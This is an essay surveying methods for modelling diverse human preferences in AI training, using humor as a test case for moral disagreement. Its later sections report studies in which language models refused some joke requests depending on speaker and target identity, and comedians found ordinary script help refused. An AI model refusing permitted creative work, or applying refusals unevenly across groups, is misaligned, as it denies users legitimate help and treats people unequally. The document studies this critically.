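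In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, who introduced jury learning, had practitioners choose juries for a system that classifies toxic online comments. The practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14 percent of the classifications. The choice of jurors could matter even more for jokes, since the HaHackathon raters agreed much less about how funny a text was than about how offensive it was. But the designer can choose only from people in the dataset, and the model's predictions will be poor for those who rated few works.

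A jury can still outvote a small group every time. To prevent this, a developer can train a model to raise the average rating from whichever group rates its output lowest. Suppose a group with 90 percent of the users gives one joke 4.5 and another 3.5, while the other 10 percent give them 1.5 and 3. The first joke has the higher overall average, 4.2 compared with 3.45, but a model trained this way would choose the second because its lowest group rating is 3, compared with 1.5 for the first.

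Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues tested this approach, which they called MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. They reported that it raised minority groups' win rates by more than 33 percent over training with a single reward model, without worsening results for the majority. With humor, though, protecting the worst-served group can favor bland choices like joke A in the earlier example. The objective also gives great influence to a tiny group whose ratings may be mostly noise.

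### Modeling how strongly people prefer

People differ in how strongly they prefer one answer to another. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) changes direct preference optimization to allow for this. The standard method multiplies the difference between two texts' rewards by a fixed number, β, to calculate how likely people are to choose the text with the higher reward. With a large β, people nearly always choose it, and with a small β their choices are close to random. MixDPO lets β vary between comparisons and learns from the data how much it varies.

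For example, if the reward difference is 30 and β is always 0.1, the model predicts that people will choose the text with the higher reward 95 percent of the time. If β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, its average is still 0.1, but the prediction falls to 82 percent. When someone chooses the other text, the standard method counts it as a serious mistake by the model. MixDPO allows for the possibility that the person may not have cared much, so it pushes on the reward difference only about a sixth as strongly.

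Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on PRISM, a collection of chatbot preferences from more than 1,500 people around the world. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with those of the same model before preference training. The standard method won 51.1 percent of these comparisons, and two versions of MixDPO won 59.6 and 62.3 percent. But on a more uniform set of preferences collected by Anthropic, the higher-scoring version won only 58.2 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for the standard method. The other version did slightly better than the standard method there, so it is the safer choice.

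The researchers also found poor results for small groups that didn't show in the overall averages. After standard training, a model tended to favor the preferred answers less strongly for education groups with few raters than for the average rater. On PRISM, both versions of MixDPO improved this measure in every demographic category the researchers examined.

As Imai and colleagues acknowledge, MixDPO models how strongly people respond to one shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. It could help with readers who barely care which joke they get, but it can't separate people who like puns from people who hate them. To serve opposite tastes, it would have to be combined with group or personal predictors.

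### What to give a stranger

Every personalized system needs a default for people it knows nothing about, and people who never rate anything will keep getting it. Tikhonov and Ivanov faced this problem in the MWAHAHA joke contest. They had planned to adapt their system to the voters using feedback from a trial round, but the contest's workflow didn't allow it, so they relied on the tastes of visitors to their own website. Their system tied with the organizers' baseline in English, so there is no sign that using these visitors' tastes helped much.

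If the format allows, a system could show a new user two or three very different jokes. The user is more likely to enjoy at least one, and the system can learn something about their taste from which one they choose. A developer who can show only one joke might pick the most popular kind, but should make it easy to ask for another.

Somebody also has to decide whose preferences set the default. A company's staff can do it quickly, as LAION's founder did with his image scorer, but then users have no say. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a more public process in Montreal. Over two years, 30 community organizations helped produce 634 ideas about good public spaces, which the project reduced to six criteria. Mushkani then trained an image generator on 37,710 comparisons that participants made between pictures. In a later workshop, residents favored the trained generator in 700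 judgments, favored the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

The trained generator won 70 percent of the judgments that expressed a preference, but in just over half of all judgments residents preferred neither. Mushkani argues that neutral answers should be discussed, not forced into a training target. The neutral answers also suggest that a default can improve things for some people without bothering most of the rest. In related studies of street images, discussion increased agreement on some criteria, but disagreements remained. A public process can make a default more legitimate, but it can't eliminate differences in taste.

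### Whether personalization narrows taste

A personalized system can narrow what people see because it learns mostly from works it selected for them. If the first surreal joke a user sees is bad, the system may predict that the user dislikes surreal humor and stop showing it. It then never gets the ratings that would correct the mistake. The user's recorded taste looks increasingly consistent, even though they might have loved other surreal jokes.

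The usual remedy is to show some works whose ratings are hard to predict, as the *New Yorker* contest does with captions that have few ratings. This can lower a user's ratings at first. Suppose a user rates familiar kinds of joke 4, would rate one unfamiliar kind in five a 5, and would rate the others 2. The system needs five attempts on average to find a kind the user would rate 5. Compared with familiar jokes, the four failures lose 8 points in total and the success gains 1, so it takes seven more jokes of the new kind to make up the difference. A system designed to maximize ratings over a year will therefore begin the search, but not one designed to maximize only the next rating.

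Surprise should be measured separately from quality, because a work can be surprising without being good. After each unfamiliar joke, an app could ask whether the user would like more of that kind. A developer could reward the system when users say yes to a joke it had predicted they would dislike. Asking people to describe their ideal joke in advance is less promising. Spangher and colleagues found that when a preference model gave more weight to written criteria, it lost some of the preference that the criteria didn't capture, and surprise was among the qualities that were hard to specify.

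Learning to like something takes longer to measure. A reader may give difficult poems low ratings for weeks and then come to prefer them, as Hume's reader moved from Ovid to Horace over twenty years. To detect this, a developer could randomly assign willing users to receive either a varied selection or only what the system predicts they will like. Three months later, both groups would choose from the same wide collection and rate what they chose. If the group given the varied selection enjoyed its choices more, the low early ratings were worth accepting.

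A higher rating later doesn't prove that the change was good for the reader, because a company could also train people to like whatever is cheapest for it to produce. Readers should know that the system is trying to broaden their taste, be able to turn the feature off, and still have access to what they liked before.

### One strong style or many

The best argument for a single house style is that people often like a writer or magazine because it doesn't try to suit everyone. A magazine whose editors love dry humor can publish jokes that many people would reject, and readers who share that taste know where to find such jokes. Its readers also see the same jokes and can quote them to each other. A system that gives every person different jokes loses some of that shared enjoyment.

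A house style is also easier to develop. Sixty readers who each make 100 choices provide 6,000 examples for one shared predictor, but only 100 for each personal one. Most readers in *LiteraryTaste* didn't have very strong tastes, so a well-chosen style might suit many of them. A few editors who know what they want can also keep the strange, risky jokes that selecting by average rating would remove.

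The case for variety is strongest when people can't easily go elsewhere. Someone who dislikes one humor magazine can buy another, but an assistant built into a phone may supply most of the jokes its owner asks for. If its developer chooses dry humor, people who love slapstick will keep getting jokes that don't suit their taste, and the 6,000 pooled examples won't help them. A large company could avoid this by offering several house styles, each with its own editors, and letting users move between them. Users could choose a style on the first day, without rating anything, and personal predictions could then help choose jokes within that style.

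## Where taste meets moral disagreement

Developers train assistants to handle moral questions much as they train them to tell jokes, by fitting one score to people's comparisons. Neither task has agreed correct answers, and in both the average can hide a minority who wanted something else. If these methods fail on jokes, it seems we should doubt them on values too.

A model's failure at judging humor suggests it will also fail at handling moral disagreement only if the failure has the same cause in both tasks. For example, a 60 percent win rate can hide two fixed camps whether people are comparing puns or views on assisted dying, because the rate is calculated the same way. But LLM judges also gave high scores to jokes that had nothing to do with the prompt, and that weakness may be specific to humor. Success at humor is even weaker evidence about moral disagreement, because a model that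 could predict everyone's favorite joke would still have no way to settle a dispute between neighbors.

### Moral claims can be wrong

Most people think that someone who defends slavery is mistaken, not just unusual. If moral views can be wrong, some disagreement among raters is error, and a developer should look for the right answer instead of preserving every view. The best reply is that a right answer doesn't help in training unless somebody can check it. Until then the developer has only people's judgments, just as the people in Hume's story had only the tasters' word that the wine tasted of leather and iron until someone found a key on a leather strap in the barrel.

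The reply is correct about ground truth, but votes are not the only evidence for moral judgments. People can also give reasons for them, and others can find a false claim or a contradiction in those reasons. Someone who says that breaking a promise is always wrong, but approves of breaking one to save a life, has to give up one of the two views, whereas a person can like one pun and dislike another without having to explain the difference.

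Ordinary preference data omits the reasons for people's judgments. Chua and colleagues point out that a single score doesn't show whether an unpopular answer is wrong or is valid on another reading of the question. People asked when Malaysia became independent may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A model trained to give only the most popular answer could drop 1963 just as it would drop a made-up date. Similarly, in a society that accepted slavery, the majority would have outvoted slavery's opponents just as it would have outvoted a crank. Chua and colleagues asked for a short written reason with every judgment, which preserves some of the missing evidence with little extra effort.

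### When people have to share one result

Taste and morality both include judgments whose results people have to share and judgments they can make for themselves. A whole street has to look at the same building, for example, while the decision to give up meat is usually left to the individual. The objection that a policy binds other people, while one person's joke need not, therefore identifies a difference between shared and individual results rather than between values and taste.

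Public space is a clear case, because residents can't each have their own version of a square. *LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Montreal project trained its image generator to depict such places. Eighteen residents compared pairs of images, using a slider to show which image in each pair was better on up to three criteria, drawn at random from accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

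The training method, direct preference optimization, requires one winner per pair, so the researchers took the majority across the criteria. If a resident preferred the left image for comfort and invitingness but the right one for accessibility, the left image won. The researchers also excluded neutral answers from training.

The trained generator often drew clearer walkways and seating, but it didn't consistently draw ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages. The majority rule may have contributed, or the generator may be bad at small details. Either way, a pleasant bench doesn't make up for a missing ramp for someone who uses a wheelchair. A city could let residents vote only on designs with step-free access. That would protect wheelchair users, but someone has to decide that access shouldn't depend on the vote.

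Two residents who joined after the workshops where the criteria were chosen showed no clear preference for the trained generator, while most of the others favored it at least slightly. Two people are too few to prove much, but residents who help define a good result may be more likely to see it in the pictures.

In a related experiment, Mushkani had 12 people score photographs of 20 Montreal streets, first alone and then as small groups after a discussion. They agreed more about how attractive the streets were than about how inclusive they were. Discussion raised agreement on both, but people still agreed less about inclusivity. On this evidence, values can be harder to agree on than taste.

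The comparison is fragile, though. In *Negotiative Alignment* (2025), an earlier paper on ratings of Montreal streets, group scores matched individual scores less consistently for attractiveness than for inclusivity. A photograph also can't show how passersby treat a stranger. And the two judgments weren't separate, since inclusivity and attractiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.54. Attractive streets may be more welcoming, or people may have judged how welcoming a street was partly by how it looked, so a developer who trained on the inclusivity scores could be training partly on taste.

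It is also unclear why discussion raised agreement. People may have learned something from one another, or they may have given in to whoever spoke most confidently. Asking them to score the streets again in private a month later would help distinguish these explanations.

Mushkani recommends using scores as benchmarks where people largely agree and holding public discussions where they don't, with a written record of who disagreed and why. Agreement alone can mislead, because a panel without wheelchair users might agree that a few steps are no problem. Mushkani's proposal partly addresses this by keeping separate results for groups such as people with impaired mobility.

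### Preferences that should not count

Someone who loves puns should get puns, but someone who wants help humiliating a coworker shouldn't get it. If averaging preferences overrides a minority that wanted something cruel, that isn't a failure. The best reply to this apparent difference between taste and values is that people have cruel preferences in humor too, and raters' comparisons can't identify them in either field. If 70 percent of raters enjoy a joke that mocks disabled people, the reward model will learn to score it highly. This reply preserves the parallel between taste and values, but it means someone has to set limits on which preferences count before averaging them.

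With offensive jokes, developers face disagreement about both taste and morals. *Don't Take it Personally* analyzes 121,622 ratings from the HaHackathon contest, in which people scored the same texts for funniness and offense. Funniness had a correlation of −0.13 with general offense (the text attacked a group or would upset many people) and −0.19 with personal offense (raters felt hurt for themselves or someone else). Squaring these correlations shows that each kind of offense accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in funniness. The link was stronger among women and older people, while men's funniness ratings had almost no relation to general offense.

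Smaller experiments also suggest that people can enjoy a joke they disapprove of. Bartolo, Ballotta and colleagues (2021) found in *Uncover the Offensive Side of Disparagement Humor* that 30 volunteers considered disparaging jokes both funny and offensive, though less offensive than inappropriate remarks that weren't funny. In *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?*, people rated jokes that broke a moral rule about as funny as other jokes, and thinking about their moral identity didn't lower their ratings.

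A system trained only on funniness won't reliably learn to avoid offense. Suppose joke A averages 4.2 for funniness and hurts 10 percent of listeners, while joke B averages 3.9 and hurts nobody. A developer could subtract a penalty of w times the share of people hurt, which gives joke A a score of 4.2 − 0.1w. Joke A then scores higher than joke B only if w is below 3. Every number except w comes from the ratings. The developer could ask people what w should be, but would then have to decide whether to give more weight to the answers of those who get hurt.

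How offensive a comment seems depends on who rates it. According to *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black participants found the same comments significantly more offensive than other racial groups did, so a system trained on White people's ratings could underestimate how offensive Black people find a comment.

Who tells the joke also matters, as the benign-violation account would predict. In one experiment described in the University of Queensland's *It's only funny... if we say it* (2019), people responded better to a gay joke when a gay person told it. In another, people saw a joke about Asian people on a mock Facebook profile. They rated it funnier, less offensive and more acceptable if the profile's owner was Asian than if he was Black or white, the researchers write in The Conversation. If listeners would give such a joke a 4 from an Asian teller and a 2 from anyone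 else, a reward model trained on equal numbers of both ratings, without information about the teller, would learn to give it a 3, which is wrong in both cases.

### Swapping the speaker and the target

Language models treat jokes differently depending on who is joking about whom. For *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 requests for jokes, half friendly and half openly malicious. They filled in the speaker and the target from a list of 33 identities, then swapped the two. For example, they asked for a one-liner in which a skinny person mocks a fat person's appearance, then for the reverse. They counted a request as refused if the model didn't supply the requested joke, even if it offered a gentler one.

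The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model refused the joke described than the same joke with the roles swapped. Each row shows the pair of jokes with the largest gap in its category, so these results are not typical. Newer models have replaced all five.

| Joke | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor person | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
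| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled person | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about a Black person | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Man about a woman | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Atheist about a Jewish person | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

The study's headline finding is that models refused jokes from privileged speakers up to 67.5 percent more often. That figure is the 67.5 percentage point gap in the first row, where Claude refused 54 more of the 80 requests when the wealthy person was joking about the poor one.

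Most of the gap probably comes from Claude being more reluctant to joke about poor people than about wealthy people, whoever is speaking. Kim and colleagues also sent the requests without naming a speaker. Adding a wealthy speaker to jokes about the poor, or a poor speaker to jokes about the wealthy, made no significant difference to any model's refusals. The speaker mattered more when people joked about their own group. Naming a fat speaker cut refusals of jokes about fat people by 31 to 45 percentage points in four of the five models.

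In other tests, the researchers kept the joke fixed and changed only who told it to whom. The models judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73 percent of the time when a White person told them to a Black person, and 44 percent of the time when the roles were reversed. To study harm, the researchers had models write the listener's reply, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each reply objected. They report that harm ratings were up to 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale for privileged speakers. No real listeners took part, so the scores measure reactions predicted by models rather than actual harm.

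One reading is that the models treat people unequally. In one example, a janitor could get a joke disparaging a software engineer, but a software engineer could not get one disparaging a janitor. Kim and colleagues argue that models should refuse malicious requests in both directions. Anthropic's instructions for Claude 3 similarly ruled out stereotyping, "including the negative stereotyping of majority groups", according to Willison (2024).

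The models may instead be paying reasonable attention to context. A rich person's joke about the poor can add to the contempt that poor people already face, and human listeners also care who is telling a joke. Kim and colleagues partly agree. They don't want models to interpret every joke the same way, because the same words can mean different things from different speakers.

Context can't easily explain all of the results. Even if Claude had refused all 40 malicious requests about poor people and none about wealthy people, that would account for only 40 of the 54 extra refusals. At least 14 must have come from the friendly requests, which included one for a lighthearted joke about someone's hairstyle. The jokes about Chinese people are also hard to explain by context, since neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to the group being mocked. A developer who wants to allow malicious requests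 about wealthy people but not poor people needs a moral argument that mocking the wealthy is acceptable, which counting raters' preferences won't provide.

### What comedians lose when a model refuses

Refusals can also silence the people they are supposed to protect. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 professional comedians who had tried writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, at the Edinburgh Fringe in August 2023 and later online workshops. One had asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion instead. Another pointed out that the model had written one from a white man's perspective. Participants described such filtering as censorship. Those models are long out of date, but the comedians already used AI in their work, so they probably did not start out hostile to it.

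Language models still refuse some requests for help with comedy. *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization* (2026) reports a survey of one stand-up community in which 71.1 percent of performers used language models to refine or check scripts. Among those who used AI, 31.4 percent had a request refused on safety grounds. Performers who had been refused were more likely than others to plan to use AI more, perhaps because heavy users encounter more refusals. The survey doesn't establish how many of the refused jokes would have hurt anyone.

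Mirowski and colleagues suggest that communities of comedians and their audiences should set the norms for their own models. This suits a comedy club, where the audience has chosen to come and the comedian answers for the jokes. It works less well once a clip reaches the people the joke is about, who had no say in the club's norms. The researchers also raise the objection that a model can't belong to a group, so it lacks the license that a gay comedian has to joke about gay people. But a gay comedian who performs the model's joke still has that license. A model could take this into account if it knew who was asking, but it usually can't verify that.

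### What developers can learn and what someone must decide

The methods for finding out what people think carry over from jokes to values almost unchanged. Developers can keep each person's judgments separate, ask the same people again later, allow "neither" as an answer, and have people check the outputs that a reward model scores highest. They can practice these methods on jokes, where mistakes usually do less harm.

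Personalization works less well for moral advice than for humor. An app can give puns to people who like puns, but an assistant that gave all its users the moral advice they liked best would tell a jealous husband that he may read his wife's messages. His wife would lose her privacy, though she never rated any of the advice. Offering him a range of reasonable views, as in Overton pluralism, might help him think, but it wouldn't protect her if he picked the view that suited him.

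Other questions need a political or ethical decision, however good the data. Before anyone votes, someone has to decide who is affected, which requests to refuse even if they are popular, and what no majority may take away. Someone also has to decide afterward whether 51 percent is enough to bind everyone else. For city projects, Mushkani proposes letting residents challenge a system's results, giving a standing panel the power to pause the system, and having the city review it on a schedule. Companies that train assistants face the same choices. A company that trains only on funniness, without ever discussing how much a hurt listener should count against a funny joke, has in effect set w, the weight on that hurt, to zero.
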